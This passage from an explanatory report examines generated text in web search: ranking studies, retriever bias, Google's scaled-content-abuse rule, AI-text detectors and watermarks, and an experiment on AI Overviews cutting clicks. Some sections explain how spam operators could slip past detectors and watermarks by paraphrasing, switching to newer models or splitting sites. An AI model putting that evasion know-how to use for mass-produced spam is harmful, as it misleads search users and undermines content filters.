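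Graphite ran a test that removes part of this problem. For each query whose results included both kinds of article, it picked one of each at random and compared their positions. The articles by people ranked higher, and the difference was too consistent to be chance. This rules out the explanation that generated articles rank lower only because they target harder queries. But the articles still came from different sites, with different links and histories. Separating a penalty on generated text from the effect of weak sites would require matched sites, half with articles written by people and half with generated ones on the same topics. None of these companies has tried that.

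Graphite and SE Ranking also have a commercial interest in the finding that raw generated text fails without expert work. Graphite sells help with getting readers from Google and chatbots, and SE Ranking sells both an AI writer and tools for improving what it writes. That is a reason to be careful with their explanations, but not to dismiss their counts, which are more detailed than anything academics have published on Google's rankings.

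### Search models that prefer generated text

Generated pages do worse than others in all of this evidence, but some search models rank them higher in laboratory tests. Dai and colleagues reported in 2023 that neural retrievers, which match by meaning as Google's RankEmbed does, often ranked a generated passage above a human-written one with the same meaning, an effect they called source bias.

To find out where the bias comes from, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. Each collection held passages by people along with versions that a language model had rewritten to keep the meaning. For each query the researchers looked at the first five results and gave position i a weight of 1/log₂(1 + i), so that first place counts 1, second 0.63, third 0.5, fourth 0.43 and fifth 0.39.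 The score is then

score = (weight of human passages − weight of generated passages) / total weight

A score of 1 means that people wrote all five passages, and −1 means that a model wrote them all. If generated passages rank first, third and fifth, the score is −0.28.

Five of the retrievers were trained on relevance labels, which pair queries with passages that people marked as good answers. These five leaned towards generated text on every collection, with scores from −0.01 to −0.34. The other eight were mixed, and some strongly favoured human writing. When Huang and colleagues gave three of those eight the same kind of relevance training, all three moved towards generated text. One retriever's score fell from 0.38 to −0.05 on the collection that supplied the labels.

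One explanation for retrievers' bias toward generated text is that passages people mark as relevant also tend to read smoothly, with more predictable wording than the average passage. The retriever learns to reward this smoothness along with the meaning, and generated text has a lot of it. However, across 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, the correlation between predictability and a retriever's score was only 0.02 to 0.03, so smoothness is probably one of several surface features that retrievers pick up. Training the retrievers against equally smooth irrelevant passages reduced the bias, as did subtracting the part of the score that tracks these features.

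No published test shows whether RankEmbed has this bias. If it does, other signals seem to outweigh it, since generated pages become rarer towards the top of Google's results. Laboratory tests compare two passages that say the same thing and have no links or history, while a generated page on the web usually competes with a page that says something different on a better-known site. For rare queries, where few pages have links or clicks, a preference for smooth text could matter more.

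Older search systems that match words do not seem to have a fixed preference for generated text. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that these systems tend to favor generated documents when a language model has rephrased the query. This could affect generated answers, because a model usually writes the search queries for them. If its wording resembles that of other models, it may find their pages more easily than a person typing a few keywords would.

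### Writing pages for answer engines

In a 2023 paper, Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term "generative engine optimisation" for shaping pages so that generated answers cite them. They reported that rewriting a page, for example by adding statistics and quotations, could raise its visibility in generated answers by up to 40%. Language models can make such changes in bulk, and the method doesn't require the statistics to be true. But if every competing page adds statistics, the advantage should disappear, much as Indig expected good text to stop mattering in ranked search.

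Later studies show which sources chatbots cite, which is a clue to what would get a page cited. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Navigating the Shift* (2026), sent 1,000 requests such as "Rank the best laptops from 1 to 10" to Google and to four AI systems. Like Grossman and colleagues, they found that the sources the AI systems cited overlapped little with Google's ranked results, from 4% for GPT-4o to 15% for Perplexity, so a page can be cited without ranking well.

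The systems that Chen and colleagues tested also favored newer pages than Google did, which helps anyone who can generate a new version of a page every month. For consumer electronics, Google's median page was 130 days old, while the medians for Claude, GPT-4o and Perplexity were between 62 and 90 days. For cars, Google's median was 493 days and the other three were between 148 and 217. The researchers could find dates for only 44% of Google's car pages, so the exact gap for cars is uncertain.

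These systems' choice of sources also works against mass-produced pages. On questions about electronics, 65% of Claude's sources and 57% of GPT-4o's were independent media and review sites, compared with 41% of Google's. An anonymous site can look like a review site without having its reputation. This may be one reason why Graphite found that 18% of the articles chatbots cited were generated, only slightly more than the 14% among articles Google ranked. The small difference may also come from the questions, since Graphite used about 1,000 for the chatbots and 31,493 for Google.

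Publishers probably have the most influence on subjects that the model knows little about. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rank products using short extracts from web pages, then shuffled the extracts. Well-known products moved by 2.3 places on average and little-known ones by 4.2. Swapping two products' names throughout the extracts moved them by 2.6 and 4.6 places, hardly more than shuffling did. Much of the movement is therefore instability, which a publisher cannot exploit. For well-known products, the model also relied on its training. About 16% of the names in its rankings appeared in none of the extracts, so no page from the search helped those products rank.

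## What it takes to filter generated pages out of search

Generated pages are rarer at the top of Google's results than on the web as a whole, but the ranking studies cannot show whether Google recognises generated text or just prefers well-linked sites. Anyone building a filter for generated pages first has to decide whether to exclude pages based on who or what wrote them, how good they are, or why someone published them.

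Filters based on authorship, quality and motive can treat the same page differently. Suppose a Polish gardener kills dandelions with boiling water, photographs the results and has a chatbot turn the notes into smooth English. A filter based on authorship might remove that page and keep a $15 human-written content-farm article by someone with no experience of lawn care. A filter based on quality should do the opposite, if it can tell tested advice from invented advice. A filter based on motive would have to establish why each of them published.

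### Google's rule on scaled content abuse

Google's spam policies prohibit scaled content abuse, defined as generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, "no matter how it's created". The rule therefore covers pages written by people as well as by AI. Google's examples include using generative AI to produce many pages that add nothing for users, copying other sites and disguising the copies with synonyms or translation, and spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are.

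Google's older rule came closer to banning machine writing. According to *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026), Google long treated automatically generated content as a violation, then in April 2022 narrowed the rule to content meant to manipulate rankings. That same month, Google's John Mueller still told website owners that text from machine-learning tools was against the guidelines. In February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google (2023) advised owners to aim for original, high-quality pages "however content is produced".

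Late that year a marketer named Jake Ward described an "SEO heist". He had taken the list of pages on Exceljet, a spreadsheet tutorial site, and used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics for a start-up called Causal. Ward claimed 3.6 million visits. According to figures Rijo cites, Causal lost more than two-thirds of its traffic between early October and mid-December, falling to 190,000 visits.

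The present rule dates from March 2024. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explains that people had found more sophisticated ways to mass-produce pages, so it was no longer always clear whether automation alone had made a bad page. A little human editing could hide the machine's part, and under the new wording it does not matter whether a machine was involved.

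Google has since applied the rule more widely without changing its wording. According to Google's *Latest documentation updates*, since April 2026 it may use public spam reports to start manual penalties, and in May it clarified that its spam policies also cover generated answers in Search. PPC Land points out that the May change added no new rules. Under the clarified policy, Google treats mass-produced pages as spam when their owners want them cited in AI Overviews, even if the pages never rank.

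According to Rijo, Google enforces the policy in two ways. SpamBrain, a machine-learning system, demotes pages without notice. Human reviewers can also impose a manual penalty, which comes with a written notice and a right to appeal. Google has never published a page count or publishing rate that triggers either action. It also tells its human raters to give the lowest score to sites built from mass-produced, worthless pages, even when the raters cannot tell how the owner made the pages. Those ratings help Google evaluate its ranking systems but do not change the ranking of individual pages.

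Breaking Google's spam policies can also cut off a site's income. Google's rules for publishers bar its ads from pages that break the policies, and since December 2024 Google has refused ads that lead to sites it removed from Search by a manual penalty. If Google finds the page, losing ads could make even a page that cost ten cents to make unprofitable, without any change in its ranking.

Google updates its spam systems several times a year. Schwartz (2026) reports in *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* that the latest update began in September and finished in October. After the August update, the search consultancy GSQi examined sites that had lost traffic. One had published template pages on a sensitive subject for many countries, and the only other text on those pages was generated. The site fits the rule exactly, but its case cannot show whether Google reacted to the templates, the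 generated text or something else.

Google cannot observe a publisher's motive, so it has to infer it from signals it can measure. One possible signal is whether a language model wrote the text.

### How detectors recognise generated text

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) presents Binoculars, a detector that needs no training on generated text. It starts with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model assigns a probability P to each word (strictly, each token) given the words before it. The word's surprise is −ln P, and log-perplexity is the average surprise. Generated text usually has lower perplexity than human text because models tend to choose likely words.

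Perplexity also depends on the subject. When asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, GPT-4 wrote a passage with higher perplexity than the average human text, because anyone writing on that subject will put unlikely words together. A detector that used only perplexity would classify the passage as human-written.

Binoculars therefore divides the surprise of the actual words by the surprise one would expect at that point in the text. Suppose that after "To clear weeds from a lawn, start by", a model gives "mowing" a probability of 0.6, "pulling" 0.3 and "singing" 0.1. The expected surprise weights each word's surprise by its probability:

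0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90

| Next word | Surprise | Surprise ÷ expected surprise |
|---|---|---|
| mowing | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| pulling | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| singing | 2.30 | 2.56 |

Binoculars averages the actual and expected surprise over the whole text, then divides the first by the second. It calculates expected surprise using the probabilities from one model and the surprises from a closely related one. After the word "capybara" in an astrophysics story, the expected surprise is high, so the denominator rises too. Hans and colleagues classify a text as generated if its score is below 0.901, and the capybara passage scored 0.73. In their 2024 tests, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's text while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human text.

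The method fails on text that models have memorized. The Bible and the Declaration of Independence appear so often in training data that models can easily predict their words. Binoculars also does poorly outside English, where it caught only 15% of generated text in the test collections that Visokay and colleagues used.

Pangram, a commercial detector, is a trained classifier. Instead of calculating a fixed ratio, it learns from labeled examples which patterns separate human from generated text. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe the training:

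1. Pangram collects about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier.
2. For some of them, a language model writes a "mirror" on the same subject. Given a human essay, for instance, a model writes a title for it and then a new essay under that title.
3. The classifier learns to separate the originals from the mirrors.
4. It then runs on the rest of the human documents. Pangram adds those that it wrongly flags to the training set, with new mirrors, and trains it again.

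The mirrors keep the classifier from relying on subject matter, since the human and generated versions of an essay are about the same thing. The last step focuses training on human texts that look generated. In Pangram's own 2024 test of 1,976 documents, its classifier was 99% accurate, while two competitors scored below 95%.

Detectors that mistake human writing for generated text particularly affect people who write in a second language. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of essays from an English test for foreign students. Emi and Spero report that Pangram flagged none of the same 91 essays. But *Style as a Confound* (2026), a study of academic writing by non-native speakers, found that two simple statistical detectors still wrongly flagged more than 99% of the texts. A search engine that used such a detector would demote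 many pages written by non-native speakers.

Ordinary chatbots have recently become good detectors too. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading models one document at a time, without examples or web access, and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully generated texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by humans, while Pangram flagged none. Unlike Pangram, the chatbots can explain a verdict and quote the passages behind it, which would help a website owner who appeals.

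### Why small error rates matter

The share of a detector's flags that are wrong depends on how common generated pages or sites are, as well as on its false positive rate. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) gives an example in which 5% of sites are mostly generated and a detector catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Of 10,000 sites, 500 are mostly generated and 9,500 are not. The detector flags the 500 and also 95 of the others, so 95 of its 595 flags, about one in six, are wrong.

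For other rates, one can adapt the precision formula for answer filters. With a generated share g, a false positive rate f and a false negative rate m,

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − g)f / ((1 − g)f + g(1 − m))

Detectors miss some generated text and wrongly flag some human text, and lowering one error rate raises the other. On one large benchmark that He and Govindan cite, the detector Binoculars missed 20% of generated texts when it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, and 27% when it wrongly flagged 1% of them.

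| Generated share (g) | False positive rate (f) | False negative rate (m) | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0% | 16% |
| 5% | 1% | 27% | 21% |
| 5% | 5% | 20% | 54% |
| 20% | 1% | 27% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.12% | 2% | 2% |

As generated pages become more common, a flag becomes more reliable, even if the detector does not improve. For the same reason, flags are more reliable in parts of the web where generated pages are more common. With the shares that Visokay and colleagues found and the error rates in the second row, about 18% of the flags on American government and university sites would be wrong, compared with 3% of those on .com sites.

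Search engines process so many pages that even a very low false positive rate would wrongly flag many people's writing. If humans wrote three-quarters of the 100 billion pages that Google processes, a rate of 1% would wrongly flag 750 million pages, and a rate of 0.01% would flag 7.5 million. A search engine can limit the harm by lowering a flagged page's rank a little instead of removing it, though the owner may never learn why the page lost visitors.

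Small tests can't establish such low rates. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos found that neither Pangram nor GPTZero wrongly flagged any of 200 human texts, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Clean test documents are also easier to classify than web pages, which mix articles with menus, disclaimers and product lists.

### Judging whole sites

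He and Govindan's system, DeGenTWeb, reduces these errors by classifying whole sites instead of single pages. It looks for sites where a model wrote most of the informational text, in these steps:

1. It downloads pages from the site and extracts the main text, leaving out menus, sidebars and similar boilerplate.
2. It discards pages with fewer than 200 tokens of English text, because Binoculars is unreliable on short passages.
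3. It discards pages that are not continuous prose, such as long bulleted lists or pages that repeat the same phrases.
4. It discards any page that shares more than half of its text with other pages on the site.
5. It runs Binoculars on 15 of the remaining pages. If the site has fewer than 15, it gives no verdict.
6. It sorts the scores and takes the deciles, meaning the values below which 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the scores fall.
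7. A simple classifier multiplies each of these nine numbers by a weight, adds them up and compares the total with a cutoff.

The deciles describe the whole range of a site's scores. On a human-written site, one or two pages may score low by accident, but the middle and upper deciles stay high. On a generated site, most of the deciles are low.

To train and test the classifier, He and Govindan needed sites they knew to be human-written or generated. They took 10,000 human sites that Common Crawl had archived in 2014. They made generated sites by replacing the main text of 1,172 such sites with text from eight language models, and built 84 more with the commercial site builders Wix and B12. They also had models polish the text of 328 human sites, which DeGenTWeb was not supposed to flag as generated.

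DeGenTWeb wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human sites and 0.6% of the polished ones. It missed 1.5% of the sites with replaced text and 2% to 3% of those from Wix and B12. Each of these rates was exceeded in only a tenth of 30 random trials. With only one page per site, it would have missed 15.2%. The discarding steps matter about as much as using more than one page. With all of them removed except the requirement that pages be in English, the false positive rate was 1.7% and the false negative rate 13.7%.

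If mistakes on different pages were independent, 15 pages would do even better. A single cutoff on the Binoculars score misses 13% of pages on generated sites, so the chance that it would miss at least eight of 15 is about one in 4,500. The actual miss rate is much higher because pages on one site resemble each other, so a detector that misjudges one will probably misjudge others.

DeGenTWeb classified 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 as mostly generated. It also classified 13.6% of the sites in Bing's top 20 results for 10,000 "how to" queries in 2025 as mostly generated. At least one such site appeared in the top 20 for 63.5% of the queries and in the top ten for 43.8%. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, at a median position of 12 compared with 11. These results are less reassuring than the Google figures, although the Google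 studies counted pages, not sites.

Many sites are too small for this method. He and Govindan sampled about 1.3 million sites from Common Crawl, and only 117,000 had 15 suitable pages. A search engine stores more pages per site than Common Crawl does, so it could judge more sites. An owner who knew about the threshold could stay below it by publishing only 14 pages on each site, but this would be expensive. Publishing 10,000 pages would take 715 sites, and at $10 a year for each web address, the addresses would cost $7,150 a year, compared with $1,000 for the text.

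### New models and the price of catching them

DeGenTWeb worked well on the models of mid-2025. Wix rebuilt its site builder in September 2026, and DeGenTWeb detected none of the 67 sites that He and Govindan made with the new version. The median page on those sites scored 0.97 on Binoculars, well within the human range, while the old Wix sites had scored 0.86. DeGenTWeb also missed every site that He and Govindan made with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other recent models. The share of sites classified as mostly generated had reached 25.0% for early 2025, and they suspect that newer models explain the dip that followed. They therefore treat all their counts as lower bounds.

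Pangram correctly classified every page in a test of 660 posts from the new Wix sites and 660 human pages from 2014. But running it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. Desai and colleagues report that GPT-6.1 Sol is about as accurate as Pangram 4.1 and cheaper, at $27 per 1,000 documents.

| Detector | Cost per 1,000 pages | Cost for 100 billion pages |
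|---|---|---|
| Binoculars on a rented processor | $0.20 | $20 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $27 | $2.7 billion |
| Pangram 4.1 | $376 | $37.6 billion |

These are list prices, and the last column is a simple multiplication. Google would run its own models on its own computers, and could check 15 pages per site instead of all of them. It could also run a cheap check first and use the expensive detector only on doubtful sites, but the cheap check couldn't rely on Binoculars scores, because the newest generated text now gets scores that look human. At $27 per 1,000 pages, checking a page costs 2.7 cents, about a quarter of what the ten-cent page cost its owner, but the search engine has to check human-written pages too.

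A trained detector also needs updating, because each new model may write differently. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on rewrites by a company's older models and tested them on rewrites by its next one, with a false positive rate of 1%. For 18 of the 20 models they could test this way, the detectors caught more than 85% of the rewrites. But they caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors.

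A search engine cannot train its detector only on the newest models, because its index holds pages written by every model since GPT-3. Detectors trained on OpenAI's latest three models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways to cover all 23 models. When they ran 23 separate detectors and flagged an abstract if any of them did, they wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all the models wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

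The commercial version of Pangram that Nakajima and Mizuno tested wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Desai and colleagues tested a later version, mostly on other kinds of text, so both results can be right. Pangram seems to rarely flag human text, but the share of generated text it catches can fall suddenly when a new model appears. The filter may have to stop more than 99% of ten-cent pages to keep the business from being profitable, so even a few months of such misses would be enough to make it profitable.

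### Text by people and models together

Detectors also need a definition of generated text, and editing makes that difficult. Desai and colleagues separate a text's ideas from its prose, since either can come from a person or a model. The Polish gardener's page has human ideas in generated prose. A freelancer who asks a chatbot whether a hair dryer kills dandelions, then puts its invented answer in their own words, produces the reverse. A prose detector would flag the gardener's page and miss the freelancer's, which is the harmful one.

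Some models can now also judge whether a person or a model came up with a text's ideas. On 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 was right 97% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 90%. For texts in which people wrote up a model's ideas, Sol's accuracy fell to 72% and Gemini 4 Argon's to 30%. The documents were stories, so the results may not carry over to texts with little plot, such as lawn advice.

Researchers also disagree about how much AI editing makes a text count as AI. The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used label a text as AI once a model has edited it, however lightly, and in one of them the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the changes pass a threshold. The two standards give opposite labels to the same lightly corrected page, so Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on such texts.

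One alternative is to measure how much a model edited a text. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word, then combines the share of the text that was edited with how heavily it was edited. A lightly edited article and an article with one rewritten paragraph can get the same total, but their word scores differ. A search engine could use those scores to leave a lightly corrected article alone and still detect that a model had written the paragraph with the weedkiller doses.

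Lightly edited text is hard to detect. In tests reported in *SnapJudge* (2026), EditLens, a detector designed for edited text, flagged 65% of heavily polished passages but only 8% of those with the smallest changes. Binoculars, another detector, flagged 18% and 5%. The underlying difficulty is that AI editing leaves no consistent stylistic pattern, according to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026). Edited text does overuse some words ("notably" was 27 times as common as in human writing), but a site owner can remove them with search-and-replace.

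Failing to catch edited text matters less for a search engine than for a teacher or a journal. If the aim is to stop mass production, the filter can let edited pages through, because careful editing by a person costs far more than ten cents.

### Watermarks and provenance labels

Search engines wouldn't need detectors if generated text carried a reliable mark. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's developer builds into its choice of words. In the best-known scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary randomly into two halves, one labeled "green", and makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check for it by repeating the splits and counting the green tokens.

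A 200-token text written by a person should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten million such texts. Unlike a detector's false positive rate, this rate can be calculated and does not depend on whether the writer is a native speaker.

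But a watermark works only if the developer cooperates. Hans and colleagues note that watermarking, like keeping a record of everything a model writes, requires full control over the model. Google could mark Gemini's text and look for the mark in its index, but it would need OpenAI's or Anthropic's keys to recognise text from their models. Anyone can run an open-weight model without a watermark, or use one to paraphrase marked text until too few green tokens remain to detect the watermark. Very short passages, or passages where only one wording is possible, leave little room for the pattern.

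If a company kept a record of its model's outputs, a search engine could check whether the model had written a given passage. But the company would have to store its users' conversations and let others search them, at least indirectly, which raises privacy problems that a watermark doesn't.

A provenance label is a signed statement of a file's origin, attached by the software that makes the file. Anyone can use the signature to check that nobody has altered the file since. These labels suit photographs and video better than web text, because the label is lost when someone copies a paragraph into a new page. They also need cooperation from the toolmaker, the publisher and the search engine. An honest publisher might use them, but someone with 10,000 generated hair-dryer pages will leave them out. A missing label isn't evidence that a page was generated while most human pages have none.

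Marks are therefore most useful for identifying text from careless or honest users of the large chatbots. They could reduce the number of pages a detector has to judge, but a page filter could not rely on them to catch people who want to avoid it.

### Evidence outside the text

Good writing is easier to fake than a site's history. Of the mostly generated sites that DeGenTWeb found in Bing's results, two-thirds already had an archived page before 2023. Among these older addresses, 19.5% had been empty or nearly unused, compared with 1.6% for other sites. CGS.org once belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies, a nonprofit, and later carried generic articles on subjects from weather to tattoos. Google's policies separately prohibit buying an old address for its reputation and filling it with worthless pages.

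Publishing speed also changed after ChatGPT. Among sites with a steady record before it, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine captured a median of 2.3 times as many new pages as before on sites that were now mostly generated, and 0.7 times as many on the others.

Sites that might look like small blogs when judged one by one can also be traced to a single operation through their ad accounts, links and source code. Google pays website owners through AdSense, its advertising service for publishers, and sites that share an AdSense number earn money for the same owner. He and Govindan found 18 sites under one number, with over 290,000 posts in total. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one invented author with a generated portrait. In another group, 32 sites had identical source code and no ads, but linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that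 sells links to boost rankings.

Combining such evidence with a detector reduces false alarms. In the example with 5% generated sites and a 1% false positive rate, the odds that a flagged site is generated are 500 to 95, or 5.3 to 1. A previously unused address is about 12 times as common among generated sites as among the others (19.5% against 1.6%). If the two signals are independent, the odds rise to about 64 to 1 for a flagged site with such an address, so only one flag in 65 is wrong instead of one in six. A filter would need other signals to catch the many generated sites whose addresses had been used before.

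Filtering by links and reputation is less precise. Even in the least-linked tier that Visokay and colleagues studied, most pages contain no generated text, so a filter that demoted the whole tier would demote more than two and a half pages without generated text for every page that contains it. The small sites with the fewest links include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, which may be the best sources on their subjects.

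User behaviour can help to identify sites that nobody chooses to revisit. Subscription or donation links appeared on 3.1% of mostly generated sites, against 8.6% of others, which suggests that mostly generated sites depend on single visits from search. Google also lets people name preferred sources, and in May 2026 those choices began to affect AI Overviews and AI Mode. Site owners with enough accounts can fake these choices, as they can fake clicks.

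### Filtering by origin or by quality

The best argument for filtering pages by origin is that origin can be measured. Google cannot check whether advice about weedkiller is true, but it can estimate with fairly low error whether a model wrote most of a large site. Origin also matters because a person's account of clearing a lawn is some evidence that somebody tried the method, while a generated account is not, however exact its heat settings are. Even an accurate generated page adds little if the search engine could have written the same text on request.

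The argument for filtering out generated text is weaker for a single page than for a whole site. A generated page may be a translation that gives people advice in their own language, or a gardener's notes in better English. The six generated articles that SE Ranking's staff revised attracted more readers than its 2,000 unedited ones. Removing pages like these would deprive users of useful material, and the writers most likely to lose visitors include those who need help with English. A filter based on authorship would also have let through Demand Media's articles, because people wrote them.

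Once site owners know that Google demotes text it recognises as generated, they have a reason to use whichever model detectors currently miss, or to pay for a paraphrasing service. Their pages would become harder to recognise without becoming more useful. A filter that measures quality well creates a better incentive, because owners can pass it by adding tests, photographs or facts that other pages lack. If a filter measures only the appearance of quality, owners will have models imitate that by inventing authors and tests.

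These weaknesses partly cancel out if a search engine uses origin to choose which sites to inspect, then judges those sites by quality. A site that publishes thousands of generated pages under one invented author deserves closer inspection. Few sites would need this, so a human reviewer or a capable model could check whether the pages repeat what is already available, contradict reliable sources or describe tests that never happened. The gardener's site would usually not reach that stage, and if it did, the photographs would count in its favour. Google's rule permits this approach, since it names generative AI as one means of abuse but requires both scale and a lack of value. It is not publicly known whether SpamBrain works this way.

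Neither test would reliably catch a single false page on a respected gardening site. The page wasn't mass-produced, its links are good, and if the subject is rare there may be no better page to contradict it. A search engine would have to determine whether hair dryers kill dandelions, or report that nobody has published a reliable answer.

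## Whether generated answers take users and clicks from web pages

A good gardening page can pass every page filter and rank first for "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" but get no visit, because the AI Overview above it has already answered the question. Google maintains that Overviews are good for websites, and many publishers disagree. Traffic figures alone cannot settle this, because a fall in visits can have several causes. Google shows Overviews for some kinds of search more than others, and chatbots spread during the same years. The best evidence comes from an experiment that hid Overviews from some people but not others.

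### An experiment that hid Overviews

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and to install a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks. The extension also checked their recent browsing to exclude people who used their computers mainly for paid surveys. PPC Land, describing a June revision of the paper, reports that 3,710 people started the first survey and 1,065 entered the study. The researchers had removed 19 people who rated search results for Google.

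The extension assigned each participant at random to one of three groups for two weeks:

- 396 people saw Google as usual.
- 374 people saw Google without Overviews. The extension removed each one and moved the other results up to fill the space.
- 295 people went to AI Mode whenever they searched.

In the first two groups, over 95% of people noticed no change or were unsure whether anything had changed, so they are unlikely to have altered their behavior to suit the study. Google produced an Overview for 42% of their searches. The April draft gives these results, where an organic click is a click on any unpaid link to another website, including a link inside an Overview:

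| Searches | Measure | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an Overview | Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| With an Overview | Searches without an organic click | 72% | 54% |
| With an Overview | Ad clicks per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Without an Overview | Organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| All | Organic clicks per search | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| All | Searches without an organic click | 60% | 50% |

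Searches without an Overview serve as a check. The extension changed nothing on those pages, and the two groups clicked about equally often.

Overviews cut organic clicks from 0.61 to 0.38 per search, a fall of 38%. Hiding them raised clicks by about 60%, but some reports mistakenly give the gain as 38%. The June revision reports 0.37 clicks with an Overview and 0.62 without, which is a fall of 39.8% from showing Overviews or a gain of about two-thirds from hiding them.

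Across all searches, Google's traffic to websites fell by 19%, or about 16% after excluding a small chance difference on searches that had no Overview. This was less than the fall on searches with an Overview, because most searches had none. If Google showed Overviews twice as often and each had the same effect, the total loss would roughly double.

Reid has argued that easier answers lead people to search more, which could make up for fewer clicks per search. Among people who stayed for the full two weeks, those who saw Overviews averaged 98 searches, and those who did not averaged five fewer. That difference could easily be chance, but the margin of error runs from about 22 fewer searches without Overviews to 12 more, so Overviews could still cause a moderate increase in searches. Total clicks are more informative. People who saw Overviews made about 16 organic clicks in two weeks from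 searches that had an Overview, and hiding the Overviews added 7.6 clicks.

Nearly all of the loss came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. There, hiding the Overview raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. Where the Overview appeared lower down, clicks were 0.68 with it and 0.69 without it. The first ranked result lost the most, and its clicks nearly doubled when the Overview above it was hidden. The difference by position suggests that Google could restore much of the traffic by moving Overviews down, but Google may already put them lower for searches where people would click anyway.

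Links inside Overviews did little to make up for the loss. These links supplied about 8% of all clicks, according to Agarwal and Sen's article about the study.

### Whether the lost clicks mattered

Reid also argues that the lost visits were mostly "bounce" clicks. If so, the people who still click when they see an Overview should be more engaged than those who click without one. The June revision found no meaningful difference between the two groups in how often people pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything else, or how long they stayed.

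This counts against Google's explanation, though the researchers could not see whether anyone bought something or subscribed. In the podcast interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen told Seufert that Google might be measuring something else or might have enough data to see effects that a study of a thousand people cannot detect. Google has not published the data behind its claim.

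At the end of the experiment, people with and without Overviews gave Google the same average scores for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it, all about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews take traffic from publishers without measurably improving search for users.

The survey supports only the weaker conclusion that Overviews probably do not change people's opinion of Google much, though they may still save people time. Participants answered once, after two weeks, and few knew that anything had changed. Someone who saved 20 minutes over 40 searches might still give Google a 4. Agarwal himself told Seufert that the survey could have missed small gains in convenience. It could detect large differences, since people in the AI Mode group rated their satisfaction more than a point lower.

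The design has other limits:

- It covered only desktop computers. On a phone, an Overview can fill the first screen, so the effect there could be larger, but nobody in this experiment searched on a phone for the researchers to observe.
- Two weeks is short. The researchers swapped the two main groups afterwards and got consistent results, so the effect did not depend on which people were in which group. But over a longer period people may learn to scroll past Overviews, or come to trust them more.
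- Participants were paid volunteers who were willing to let researchers record their browsing, and the study excluded people who rarely browse.
- Hiding Overviews from 374 people does not change what competitors offer. If Google removed them for everyone, some users might move to chatbots, and websites would not get all of the lost clicks back.

These limits make it harder to say how much Overviews reduce clicks across all of Google's users, but they give little reason to doubt that Overviews reduced clicks for the people in the study.

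### People sent to AI Mode

The AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people who saw Google as usual, and 70% of their searches led to no organic click. Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, including any follow-up questions, so the number of clicks per question was probably lower. The 0.36 is close to the 0.38 for ordinary searches with an Overview. AI Mode may therefore reduce clicks on nearly every search by about as much as Overviews do on about two-fifths of searches.

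This comparison is much weaker than the main one because many people left the group, either by uninstalling the extension or by installing another that forces Google to show plain links. Those who remained rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower than the usual group did, and ease of finding information 0.87 points lower. They probably disliked AI Mode less than those who left, so these ratings likely understate the dislike.

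But the extension sent every search to AI Mode, even when people only wanted to open a particular website, a task for which few would choose a conversation. The ratings are good evidence that people don't want AI Mode to replace ordinary search entirely, but we can learn little from them about what people think of it when they choose to use it.

### Comparisons without random assignment

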